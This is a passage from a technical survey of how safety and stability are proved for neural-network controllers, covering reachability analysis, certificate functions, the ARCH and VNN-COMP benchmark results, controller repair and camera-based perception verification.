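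If no enclosure touches an unsafe state, the tool has proved the robot safe for the whole period. If one does, the tool returns "unknown".

### How a small excess grows

Each enclosure is the starting set for the next, so any excess carries forward and can grow. Suppose the robot that halves its distance starts somewhere between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts the command between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding the two ranges puts the next position between −1.5 and 1.5. Each further step multiplies the width by 1.5. After ten steps the enclosure is about ±57.7, while the true range is about ±0.001.

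The extra width comes from combinations that cannot occur, such as $x = 1$ with $u = 0.5$, because the network commands +0.5 only at $x = -1$. If the analysis keeps the command as a function of the position, the update becomes $x' = x - 0.5x = 0.5x$, and the enclosure after ten steps is the true range.

Most networks are not linear, so some error remains even when the tool keeps this link. Suppose the network computes the same command from two ReLUs:

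$$u = -0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

If $x$ lies between $-w$ and $w$, both neurons are unstable. The zonotope approximation then gives $u = -0.5x$ plus an error of up to $0.25w$ in either direction, so the next position lies within $\pm 0.75w$. The enclosure now shrinks, but more slowly than the true range of positions. After ten steps it is about ±0.056, which is some 58 times as wide as the true range.

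Splitting the starting set at zero removes the remaining error. In each half, both neurons have a fixed sign, so the approximation is exact, and the robot never crosses into the other half. With real controllers, splitting the starting set rarely removes all the error, but smaller starting sets still reduce it.

Boxes overestimate the reachable states in another way when the state has several dimensions. If the plant rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result is 1.41 times as wide as the original square, although the set itself hasn't grown. Drawing a new box after each of ten such steps makes the final box 32 times as wide as the true set.

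### Enclosing the plant's motion

A physical system moves continuously, while the network updates its command only at intervals, commonly every 0.1 s in the benchmarks. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, which presents the tool DiffReach, describes the usual procedure for checking such a loop.

1. At an update, the tool bounds the network's command over the current enclosure, for example with CROWN. This gives a linear function of the state plus an error interval.
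2. The tool holds the command constant, as the robot would, and encloses the plant's motion until the next update, usually in several smaller time steps. This enclosure includes the states in between, since the robot could hit something between two updates.
3. The enclosure at the end of the interval becomes the input to the next update.

A tool loses the links between variables if it converts the enclosure to plain intervals when passing it from the plant to the network. DiffReach avoids this by using the same kind of linear function for the plant and the network.

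For the plant, many tools use Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that is certain to contain the polynomial's error. Suppose the plant is $\dot{x} = -x$, with a starting state $x_0$ between −1 and 1, and the tool wants to enclose the next 0.1 s. It begins with the rough solution $x_0(1 - t)$ and guesses an error of at most 0.01. Next, it substitutes the rough solution and its guessed error back into the integral form of the equation,

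$$x(t) = x_0 - \int_0^t x(s)\,ds.$$

The new error is at most $t^2/2 + 0.01t$, which is 0.006 at $t = 0.1$. This fits inside the guess, so the guess was a valid bound. If it hadn't fit, the tool would have tried a larger interval.

Taylor models work best on small sets. A Taylor expansion approximates a function around one point, and for some functions it becomes useless a short distance away. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, show this with $1/(1 + 25x^2)$. Its Taylor series around zero converges only within 0.2 of zero, so over the interval from −1 to 1 a higher degree makes the result worse. At degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times wider than the function's true range. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which is fitted to the whole interval, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as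 wide as the true range. Functions that switch sharply between two modes of control cause the same difficulty, which is worst near the switching point. On some closed loops, changing only the type of polynomial changed the verification result from "unknown" to "proved".

Xie and Alanwar store their enclosures as polynomial zonotopes, as does CORA. Unlike an ordinary zonotope, a polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of the coefficients. If a robot's speed is $a$ and its air drag is $a^2$, the possible pairs lie on a curve. A polynomial zonotope can represent that curve exactly, while an ordinary zonotope has straight sides and must cover it with a wider shape. Plants whose equations contain only sums and products therefore need no approximation in principle, although tools still simplify the sets to keep them manageable. Sigmoids, sines and similar functions always need an approximation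 and an error term.

### Several steps at once, or smaller pieces

Another way to limit the error is to analyse several time steps as one problem. *Closing the Loop* joins copies of the controller and the plant, one pair for each step, into one large network. Bounds on the final state then depend directly on the starting state, without boxes around the states in between. The branch and bound procedure can split a neuron at any step, or divide the range over which it approximates the plant. However, the problem grows with every step added. One comparison covered ten steps and used a network with random weights in place of the plant. Running CROWN over all the steps jointly gave slightly tighter enclosures than DiffReach, which works through them one by one, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster.

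Cutting the starting set into pieces is simpler, and the pieces can be analyzed in parallel. In one DiffReach test, using eight pieces reduced the volume of the enclosure from 92 to 28 and raised the running time from about 2 to 5 milliseconds. DiffReach also enclosed 100 steps of a swarm of six linked quadrotors, with 72 state variables, in 0.2 seconds. On average, the enclosure was 1.37 times as wide in the position variables as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. Longer runs remained difficult. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, 42% of the enclosures grew without limit, and splitting on the tilt and heading angles reduced this only to 24%.

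### Twelve closed-loop benchmarks

The ARCH competition tests these methods on a shared set of problems. In 2026, according to Sasaki and colleagues, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server. The organisers don't rank the tools. Each team may adjust its settings for every problem, so the results show what experts can achieve with a tool, which may be more than a new user could.

The table gives results for three of the tools. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously, so its results are not directly comparable.

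| Problem | Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart on a spring (TORA), ReLU controller | Stay within limits for 20 s | Proved, 9 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 66 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | Reach a small goal region within 10 s | Proved, 8 s | Proved, 11 s | Proved, 7 s |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | Avoid an unsafe region for 3 s | Proved, 5 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 7 s |
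| Double pendulum, first controller | Stay within wide limits for 1 s | Unknown | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, second controller | Stay within narrower limits for 0.4 s | Refuted, 6 s | Refuted, 1 s | Refuted, 0.4 s |
| Quadrotor | Reach a target altitude and hold it, over 5 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | Stay below a speed limit for 40 s | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

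No tool is best on every problem. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and six of them, the positions and velocities, start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CORA proved the specification in 33 s. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when its team reduced the range to between −0.004 and 0.004. Each of the six ranges was then a hundredth as wide, so the proof covers a trillionth of the original starting volume.

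The cart-pole benchmark, in which a cart balances a pole, is difficult because its controller issues a command every 0.02 s for ten seconds, so the error can build up over 500 steps. CORA proved the specification only for a starting set 40% as wide as the original in each dimension, and no other tool proved it at all.

The spacecraft docking problem remained unsolved for another year, even though its plant equations are linear and the simulated runs looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance from the other spacecraft, so the boundary between safe and unsafe states is curved. The problem also leaves little room for overestimating the spacecraft's speed. When it starts at the closest distance and highest speed allowed, it moves at about 0.396 m/s, and the limit there is about 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach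 could prove the specification after its team halved the range of starting velocities.

The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the returning tools proved and refuted essentially the same problems. The clearest progress was in speed, with JuliaReach's time on the first double pendulum controller falling from 40 minutes to 14.

### Collision avoidance in the loop

One of the 12 benchmarks, VerticalCAS, addresses the question that the ACAS Xu proofs left open. VerticalCAS is related to ACAS Xu and advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Once a second, the network for the previous advisory takes the other aircraft's relative altitude, the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation, and it scores the nine possible advisories.

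At the start, the other aircraft is 129 to 133 ft below, and 25 seconds remain before horizontal separation is lost. The pilot is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s. The vertical gap must exceed 100 ft at each of the next ten steps. The pilot may respond to an advisory more or less strongly within set limits, so the teams tested two cases. In one, the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. In the other, the pilot always chooses the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

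| Starting descent rate | Middle acceleration | Worst-case acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 ft/s | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 ft/s | Refuted | Refuted |

Under worst-case acceleration, the tools could prove only one of the four starting rates safe. At two of the others, descents of 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s, no network or other controller could meet the specification from a start of 129 ft above the other aircraft. According to the benchmark's equations, a pilot who starts there and descends at 25.5 ft/s will be less than 100 ft above the other aircraft after two seconds, even with the strongest permitted climb from the first moment. At 28.5 ft/s the gap is smaller still.

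The result at 22.5 ft/s depends on how strongly the pilot responds. If the network advises a climb at once, the middle response keeps the vertical gap above 102 ft, but the weakest permitted response lets it shrink to just under 98 ft after three seconds. A proof about the network alone would not show this difference, because the advisory is the same in both cases. The aircraft are not about to collide, since they still have more than 20 seconds of horizontal separation. Whether the specification should require a vertical gap so early is a question of validation.

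### Working backwards from the danger

A tool can also work backwards from the unsafe states to find which earlier states lead there. When disturbances affect the motion, it has to distinguish states that *may* lead there from states that *must*. Suppose a gust can push the robot on the track by up to 0.1 m at each step, so that $x' = 0.5x + \epsilon$ with $\epsilon$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The robot may be within 0.5 m of the target after one step if it starts within 1.2 m of it, but this is certain only if it starts within 0.8 m.

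If the region within 0.5 m is dangerous, the robot has to stay out of the larger set, so any approximation must overestimate that set. Only the smaller set guarantees arrival when the region is the goal, so the approximation must then underestimate the smaller set.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to compute both sets for nonlinear plants. For the "may" set, the method encodes the network and an enclosure of the plant's equations as a mixed-integer program. A solver then finds the lowest and highest value of each state variable from which the next state can fall in the target region. These bounds form a box in which the plant's equations are easier to enclose tightly, so the procedure is repeated within it. On the attitude benchmark, this repetition made the set about 200 times smaller. For the "must" set, the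 method tests a candidate box and keeps it only if a forward analysis confirms that every state in it leads to the target region.

FABRIC then combines the two directions, following the robot forwards for most of the period and working backwards for the last few steps. It proves that the robot avoids danger by showing that no forward enclosure touches an unsafe state and that the last one does not overlap any of the backward "may" sets. It proves that the robot reaches its goal by showing that the last forward enclosure lies inside the "must" set.

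This saved time on only one of three benchmarks, the unicycle. For the largest of the three unicycle controllers, forward analysis alone took 2,928 s, while FABRIC took 793 s to check both the goal and the unsafe states, using 47 forward steps and three backward steps. On the cart benchmark, forward analysis took 3 s and FABRIC took 26 s. For the largest attitude controller, FABRIC took about twice as long as forward analysis, although FABRIC was faster for the unsafe states alone.

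### Repairing a controller that fails

When a check fails, engineers first need to know whether the failure is real. CORA's developers begin by simulating random runs. If a run violates the specification, they repeat that run with set-based analysis, because rounding errors make an ordinary simulation unreliable as proof. A confirmed counterexample may show that the specification is too strict, as in VerticalCAS, or that the controller needs to change.

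Fixing the controller is harder than blocking the last command before a crash, because the mistake may have come several steps earlier. A car approaching an obstacle, for example, may already be going too fast for any command to prevent a collision. Retraining can correct the mistake, but it changes the network everywhere and may introduce new failures.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the failed analysis to locate the mistake. Its method, ReachECO, applies to learned controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each, so the analysis does not have to approximate the network.

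1. ReachECO computes enclosures forwards until one of them might enter an unsafe state at the next step.
2. It searches for a different command that keeps every state in that enclosure safe.
3. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for a command that allows a safe continuation for two steps. It keeps going back, and extending the continuation, until it finds one or reaches the start.
4. Different failures may call for different commands in the same cell, so a solver looks for one command per cell that resolves all of them and prefers solutions close to the original controller.
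5. ReachECO changes those cells and resumes the forward analysis from the earliest step affected.

If this process ends in a repaired controller, the same analysis has already proved it safe. On a car-following task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers that Kresse and colleagues had trained, taking about 19 s for each. The reachable sets eventually stopped growing, so these proofs hold for all future time. The researchers also retrained five conventional networks for 200,000 steps with a penalty for unsafe behaviour, but none became safe in every simulated run.

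They also proved three controllers for spacecraft docking safe until the spacecraft had docked, which took more than 850 steps. The starting region included all of the one used in the ARCH competition. One controller needed no repair. Another had been safe in only 76% of simulated runs from the starting region, and ReachECO made it provably safe by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The competition problem is still open because it specifies a conventional network, but an engineer who can choose the type of controller may be able to avoid much of the difficulty.

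ReachECO may repair a controller that was already safe. In a third task, a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 runs, but the analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 s and then proved the car safe. The simulated runs almost never entered some of the changed cells. These cells may contain rare failures that the simulations missed, or the enclosures may have been too wide. Computing the exact reachable set would show which explanation is right, but this problem is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

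The search for a safe continuation also takes more computation when the mistake happened many steps earlier. With starting distances of up to 100 m in the car-following task, ReachECO had to search at least 11 steps ahead. Trying 11 possible commands at each step was infeasible, and the method succeeded only after the researchers limited the search to full braking or gave it a list of the states from which failure was unavoidable.

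## How can safety or stability be proved for all future time?

A reachability proof covers only the time up to a stated limit. A warehouse robot may run for years, and at one command every 0.1 s it takes more than 300 million steps a year, far too many to bound the robot's possible states after each one. Certificate functions avoid this problem by showing that a single step preserves a property, so once the property is true, it remains true after every later step.

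### A set the robot cannot leave

Take the robot on the track again, with $x' = x + u$ and a network that computes $u = -0.5x$. The aim is to show that a robot that starts within 1 m of the target never gets farther away than that. Plain intervals, as before, put the next position between −1.5 and 1.5, so the check fails. Splitting the range at zero changes the result:

- If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the command lies between −0.5 and 0, and the next position between −0.5 and 1.
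- If $x$ lies between −1 and 0, the command lies between 0 and 0.5, and the next position between −1 and 0.5.

Both results lie inside the original range, so a robot within 1 m of the target is still within 1 m after one step. The same argument applies to each later step, so by induction the robot never leaves that range. The bounds are loose, since the true next position is between −0.5 and 0.5, but the excess cannot build up because the bounds are computed for only one step.

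Control theorists call such a set invariant. The set of all states that look safe is often not invariant. The stopping robot is clear of the obstacle when it is 0.1 m away and moving at 1 m/s, yet it is about to crash. Somebody has to find a set that contains every starting state, contains no unsafe state, and holds on to every trajectory that enters it. A barrier function $B$ describes such a set as the states where $B \le 0$. With $g$ for one step of the closed loop, it must meet three conditions:

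1. $B(x) \le 0$ for every starting state.
2. $B(x) > 0$ for every unsafe state.
3. If $B(x) \le 0$, then $B(g(x)) \le 0$.

For the robot on the track, $B(x) = |x| - 1$ works if every position more than 1 m from the target counts as unsafe.

Continuous time has no next step, so the third condition instead requires $B$ to be decreasing along the motion at every point on the boundary $B = 0$. A trajectory then cannot cross from the safe side to the unsafe side. The verifier only has to examine the boundary, but it must first locate it.

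### Functions that fall at every step

Invariance alone doesn't show that the robot gets anywhere. If the network always returned $u = 0$, the robot would stay within 1 m of the target by standing still. To prove that it reaches the target, control engineers use a Lyapunov function $V$, which behaves like a store of energy that the closed loop keeps draining. It is zero at the equilibrium $x^*$, the state where the robot should come to rest, and positive everywhere else. At every other state, one step must lower it:

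$$V(g(x)) < V(x) \quad \text{for all } x \ne x^*.$$

Li and colleagues use a stronger version, $V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x)$, which requires $V$ to shrink by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$ at each step. After $t$ steps, $V$ is at most $(1-\kappa)^t$ times its starting value. For the robot on the track, $V(x) = |x|$ works with $\kappa = 0.5$. With the overshooting network $u = -2.5x$, $|x|$ grows by half at every step, so the check fails.

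The conditions usually hold only in some region around the equilibrium, and the trajectories must not leave that region. This is a problem in practice because verifiers take boxes as input, and a box is often not invariant. Suppose one step of a closed loop with two state variables rotates the state by 45 degrees about the origin and shrinks it by 10%. The corner $(1, 1)$ of the square from −1 to 1 moves to $(0, 1.27)$, which is outside the square. But $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ falls by 19% at every step, so no trajectory leaves the disc $V < 1$.

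Li and colleagues keep the box $\mathcal{B}$ as the input region and weaken the claim instead. For every $x$ in the box, the verifier must show that

$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \bigl(V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and }\ g(x) \in \mathcal{B}\bigr).$$

States with $V(x) \ge \rho$ pass the check automatically. In the example with $\rho = 1$, this exempts the corners, and the check succeeds. Every state in the disc is then in the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the closed loop settles at the equilibrium.

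The same approach can cover disturbances, which enter the check as additional inputs. If a gust can push the robot on the track by up to 0.1 m per step, then $V(g(x)) \le 0.5\,V(x) + 0.1$. The distance still falls whenever it exceeds 0.2 m, so the robot approaches the zone within 0.2 m of the target, though it may never settle at the target. Li and colleagues' general theorem gives the same 0.2 m, which is the size of the disturbance divided by $\kappa$.

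### The problem at the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, $V$ is zero and cannot fall, so a strict decrease cannot hold throughout any box that contains that point. Suppose a verifier uses plain intervals on positions between $a$ and $b$, with $0 \le a < b$. The next position is at most $b - 0.5a$, and the current $V$ is at least $a$, so the bounds prove a decrease only if $b < 1.5a$. Twelve boxes are enough to cover all positions from 1 cm to 1 m on one side of the target. But a box that touches the target has $a = 0$, so it fails this condition however small it is, and branch and bound would keep halving it forever. Tighter bounds reduce the overestimate, but even exact bounds cannot prove a strict decrease over a box that contains the equilibrium.

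One remedy is to leave out a small region around the equilibrium and check the decrease only where $c_1 \le V(x) \le c_2$. With $c_1$ set to 1 cm, checking the twelve boxes on each side proves that the robot gets within 1 cm of the target. The invariance argument above, scaled down to 1 cm, then shows that the robot stays there. This second check is needed because a single step might carry it out again.

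The other remedy is a small tolerance. In Li and colleagues' sample code, $\kappa$ is 0.1 and the decrease may fall short by up to one millionth. The condition is then $V(g(x)) < 0.9\,V(x) + 10^{-6}$, which guarantees that $V$ falls to about $10^{-5}$, but not that it falls further. Both remedies prove that the robot ends up very near the equilibrium, which is slightly weaker than proving that it converges to the equilibrium.

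### Training a certificate

When the certificate $V$ is a trained network, researchers check it by combining the controller, the plant and the certificate into one function. Given a state, this function computes the command and the next state, evaluates $V$ at both states, and returns the difference between the two values. A verifier can bound this function like any other network. In continuous time, the function must also include the gradient of $V$, so α,β-CROWN adds the gradient calculation to the function before computing bounds. The verifier doesn't need to check that $V$ is positive away from the equilibrium if the designer chooses a formula for $V$ that guarantees it.

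A certificate is usually trained in a loop. The trainer fits the network to sampled states, and a verifier then looks for a counterexample, a state that violates the conditions. If it finds one, the trainer adds that state to the data and starts again. According to Li and colleagues, this loop typically needs a carefully designed starting network, and the result may be hard to verify even when it is correct. They recommend certified training, which uses the verifier's worst-case bounds during training. The trainer divides the state space into boxes, penalises the network for every box where the bounds don't show that the conditions hold, and splits the boxes that don't improve. For a model of a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, verification was five times as fast after certified training as after training on counterexamples.

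In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) remove the separate verification step. Their training loss adds up the worst violations of the three barrier conditions, computed with zonotopes over whole sets of states, so the certificate is proved once the loss reaches zero. To find the boundary, the program repeatedly splits the state space and discards every piece in which $B$ cannot be zero.

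They tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine state variables. With settings chosen for each system, training succeeded from all ten random starting networks and took an average of 0.5 to 19 seconds on a laptop, depending on the system. On a linear system with eight variables, it took 1 second, while FOSSIL, a tool that uses the counterexample loop, took 48 seconds on average and succeeded in eight of ten runs.

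These results are weaker evidence about robots than the number of variables suggests. None of the 13 systems has a neural controller. Every system with more than three variables had a certificate with a single linear layer, so the boundary between safe and unsafe was flat. The slowest case had only two variables, but its equations contain an exponential and a squared sine, and it needed the deepest certificate. Kranzlmüller and colleagues conclude that the size of the certificate depends more on the form of the equations than on the number of variables.

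The conditions apply only while the state remains in the box under study, so the certificate covers all future time only for trajectories that never leave it. In the nine-variable system, the box runs from −0.3 to 0.3 in every variable, and the first variable rises at a rate of about 1 per unit of time, so every trajectory leaves within about 0.6 time units. Li and colleagues prevent such exits in their continuous-time stability check by requiring the motion to point inwards wherever the certified region touches a face of the box.

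### Certificates as competition problems

Two benchmarks in the 2026 VNN-COMP consist of certificates for closed loops. The first, cersyve, covers control tasks with two to six state variables. Each problem combines the certificate, the controller, the plant and the safety constraint into one network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The verifier has to show, over the whole bounded state space, that every state the certificate accepts satisfies the constraint and that no step leads out of the accepted set. The benchmark includes each certificate both as first trained and after fine-tuning.

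The competition used 12 of these problems and allowed about a minute and a half for each. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck solved all of them, proving six certificates valid and refuting the other six. SuperSimple, the basic tool that never splits, refuted all six faulty certificates but proved none of the valid ones.

The other benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the stability of a planar quadrotor with six state variables. Each of its 80 problems covers a ring of states $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$, which leaves out the equilibrium. With about half a minute per problem, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 and found counterexamples for the other 12. No other tool completed a proof. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, so its tool had an advantage, but Vibecheck's equal score shows that solving the problems doesn't depend on one team's methods.

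LSNC-ReLU replaces the quadrotor's equations, which contain sines and cosines, with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that more tools can attempt the problems. The 68 proofs therefore apply to the approximation. They would extend to the original equations only if someone bounded the approximation error and included it in the check, for example as a disturbance.

### Trajectories that approach each other

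A Lyapunov function suits a robot that should come to rest at one known state, but a drone that follows a changing route has no such state. Control theorists instead use contraction, which means that any two trajectories of the closed loop approach each other at an exponential rate. If one of them is the planned route, the robot converges to it. On the track with $u = -0.5x$, the gap between two robots halves at every step wherever they start. In most systems, the ordinary distance between two trajectories can grow for a while before they converge. The proof then needs a contraction metric, a measure of distance that varies from state to state and under which the gap always shrinks.

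Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train the metric and the controller together. The contraction condition applies to a matrix that depends on the state. Bound propagation gives an interval for each entry of the matrix over a whole box of states, and the program must check the worst combination of entries. With ten state variables, the matrix has 100 entries, and trying both ends of every interval would require checking more than $10^{30}$ combinations. An earlier theorem about interval matrices reduces this to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, which a GPU can check in parallel.

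The way the condition is written also affects whether an interval method can prove it. In one example with a single state variable, the method placed the quantity that must not be positive between −5.75 and 1.5. After the researchers rewrote the formula in an algebraically equal form with fewer repeated variables, the same method placed it between −5 and 0, which is enough for a proof.

For a quadrotor model with ten state variables, the program produced a controller, a metric and a verified region in under ten minutes, not counting compile time. Ten is the largest state dimension among the neural controllers in this section, but the result is weaker than a Lyapunov proof in that the region need not be invariant. The guarantee covers two trajectories only while both, and the shortest path between them, remain inside the region. Li and colleagues instead prove first that a region is invariant,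 then check contraction within it. Their check takes a state and a small displacement as inputs, so it has twice as many inputs as the system has state variables.

### Starting from a proof about the plant

It is also possible to prove safety before there is a network. Any controller keeps the robot on the track within 1 m of its target if, for every $x$ between −1 and 1, its command satisfies

$$-1 \le x + u \le 1.$$

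A control envelope is a rule that specifies which commands are safe in each state and lets the controller use any of them. Once somebody has proved that the envelope keeps the plant safe forever, it becomes the specification for the network, and a verifier has to check only the network's inputs and outputs. The networks $u = -0.5x$ and $u = -1.5x$ both pass. The second overshoots the target but always ends up closer to it. The network $u = -2.5x$ fails at $x = 1$, where it commands −2.5 and the envelope allows nothing below −2.

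VerSAILLE, a method by Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, takes this approach. The envelope comes from a proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The resulting specifications often multiply variables, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer therefore also developed a procedure that lets these verifiers handle nonlinear ones.

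In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) give a similar proof for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration gets too high. In the model, each dose makes the concentration rise to a peak and then decay exponentially. The envelope allows a dose if the current concentration plus the peak from that dose stays within the limit. The researchers used Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written by a person, to show that this rule keeps the concentration within the limit after any number of doses, as long as each dose peaks before the next one.

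Although the model contains exponentials, the peak is proportional to the dose, so the condition on the network is linear and Marabou can check it. The Rocq proof also holds for patients with different rates of absorption and elimination, so only the network check has to be repeated with each patient's values. The rule only guards against overdoses, and even a network that never gave the drug would satisfy it.

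With this approach, the verifier does not have to handle the plant's equations, but people have to do more work. They have to find an envelope, prove it correct, and reduce it to a condition that a network verifier can check.

### When no certificate turns up

Apart from the envelopes, the examples here have at most ten state variables. A robot arm with six joints has 12, an angle and a speed for each joint. More variables mean more boxes to check, and the certified region may also shrink relative to the box around it. For example, a disc that touches the sides of its square fills 79% of it, but a ball fills only 8% of its box in six dimensions and 0.25% in ten. A learned certificate can take other shapes that cover more of the box, but these are harder to verify.

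If the search for a certificate fails, the robot may still be safe. In the rotating example, every trajectory spirals in to zero, but a verifier rejects the candidate $V = \max(|x_1|, |x_2|)$ because it rises from 1 to 1.27 when the state moves from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 1.27)$. The counterexample rules out this function but does not settle whether the system is stable.

Experiments by Kranzlmüller and colleagues show that success can depend heavily on the program's settings. For one system with three variables, a certificate with one hidden layer failed in all ten runs when the program located the boundary with a single round of splitting, but succeeded in all ten with a second round. The system was equally safe in both cases, so a failed run does not show that a system is unsafe. To show that a closed loop is unsafe, an engineer needs a trajectory that starts in the permitted region and reaches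 an unsafe state.

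## What can be proved when the robot sees through a camera?

The networks in the closed-loop proofs so far took a few physical quantities as input, such as a distance, a speed or an angle. An engineer can easily write down the region of these inputs in which a property has to hold. If the stopping robot has a camera instead of a distance sensor, its network takes images as input. A verifier can bound the network's outputs over a given set of images, but the engineer can't specify which images belong in the set, because nobody can define a pallet in pixel values.

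Covering all possible images instead is impractical, because an image has too many inputs to split. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) compares two controllers that steer an aircraft along a runway. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Katz of Reluplex.) The controller that receives the aircraft's state has two inputs, while the one that receives an image has 128, even after the image has been shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Hardly any of the possible combinations of pixel values look like a runway.

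Researchers therefore replace the missing set with one that they can write down.

### Small changes to recorded pixels

The simplest replacement starts from a recorded image $\mathbf{x}^0$ and lets every pixel value change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$|x_i - x_i^0| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The network's answer must stay the same throughout this set. The set is a box, so verifiers can use it directly.

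One such benchmark in the 2026 VNN-COMP uses a simplified version of YOLO, a family of object-detection networks that draw labelled boxes around the objects in an image. Ladner and colleagues describe this version as having a much smaller core. It takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels and proposes five boxes in each of 169 grid cells. The property holds if, after any allowed change to the image, at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 66 of 72 problems, and no tool found a violation. However, the property does not rule out false detections elsewhere in the image, which could make a robot brake unnecessarily.

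Results on traffic signs were much worse. That benchmark has three networks whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. Two of them correctly recognise over 95% of German test signs. In 36 of the 45 problems, α,β-CROWN found a small change to the image that altered the network's answer, and no tool proved that the answer would stay the same in any of the 45. The developers of the YOLO network had trained it to resist such changes, which may explain part of the difference.

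Even a successful proof of this kind does not cover most of what happens in front of a camera. If a sharp edge between black and white moves by one pixel, each pixel it crosses switches from one to the other, a far larger change than $\varepsilon$ allows. The box therefore excludes the same pallet seen from a centimetre further left, although it contains countless patterns of faint noise that no camera will ever record.

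### Moving the camera

The MetaRoom benchmark, also part of VNN-COMP, uses camera movements to define how the images can vary. Its two small networks recognise 20 kinds of object in indoor scenes. The developers had dense three-dimensional scans of the rooms, so they could compute the image from any nearby camera position. They shifted the camera along one axis by up to about 0.00001 m, or turned it by up to about 0.00025 degrees, and recorded each pixel's lowest and highest values. The verifier has to show that the label is correct for every image within those limits. Three tools each solved 99 of the 100 problems, proving 93 and finding counterexamples to 6.

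The shift is only 0.01 mm, and the turn moves the centre of the view by only about 0.04 mm on a wall ten metres away.

Part of the difficulty comes from converting a movement into limits on pixels. Suppose a camera movement can shift an edge across three neighbouring pixels, with dark to the left of the edge and bright to the right. The three pixels can then show only four patterns. Separate limits for each pixel allow eight, including bright-dark-bright, which no position of the edge produces. A MetaRoom image has 5,376 colour values, so separate limits on them turn a movement along a single line into a box with 5,376 dimensions. The verifier has to prove the property for every image in the box, including the impossible ones.

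### Targets of known shape

For a few objects, a formula for the pixels does exist. Runway markings are flat and have standard dimensions, so geometry determines where they appear in an image taken from a given position and angle. In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) use this geometry to work backwards from an image to the camera poses (positions and orientations) that could have produced it.

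Before the robot starts, the program divides the possible poses into hundreds or thousands of boxes. For each box, it computes a region of the image that contains every place the target could appear. When an image arrives, the program discards all boxes that could not have produced it, then narrows the rest by comparing the corners of the target with the pixels in the image. The remaining boxes are certain to contain the true pose if the target is in view, the camera registers its edges reliably, and the number of stray pixels stays under a set limit.

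The result contained the true pose for all 100 simulated runway images and all 138 real images of a road sign for slow vehicles. The real images came from an event camera. After basic noise removal, the program took about two seconds per image and reduced the possible poses to 1.17% of the original volume on average. Because the volume has six dimensions, each range would still be almost half as wide as before if all six shrank equally. In that case, a sideways position that could initially vary by 1 m would still be uncertain by almost 0.5 m.

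The method also does not verify a trained network, because it replaces the perception network. It needs a target whose exact shape is known beforehand, so it cannot be used for pedestrians.

### A network in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues take a different route and train a second network to imitate the camera. Their aircraft is a Cessna that taxis at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. The controller network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, $p$, and its heading error, $\theta$, and a simple rule turns the two estimates into a steering angle:

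$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}.$$

The hats mark estimated values. An aircraft that appears to be one metre off the centreline but correctly aligned steers back by 0.74 degrees.

The researchers collected 10,000 runway images from a flight simulator, each labelled with its true $p$ and $\theta$. They used these to train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the recorded ones. The two are trained against each other, so both improve. The generator takes as input the two state variables, $p$ and $\theta$, and two latent variables. The latent variables have no fixed meaning, but they account for differences between images of the same state, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

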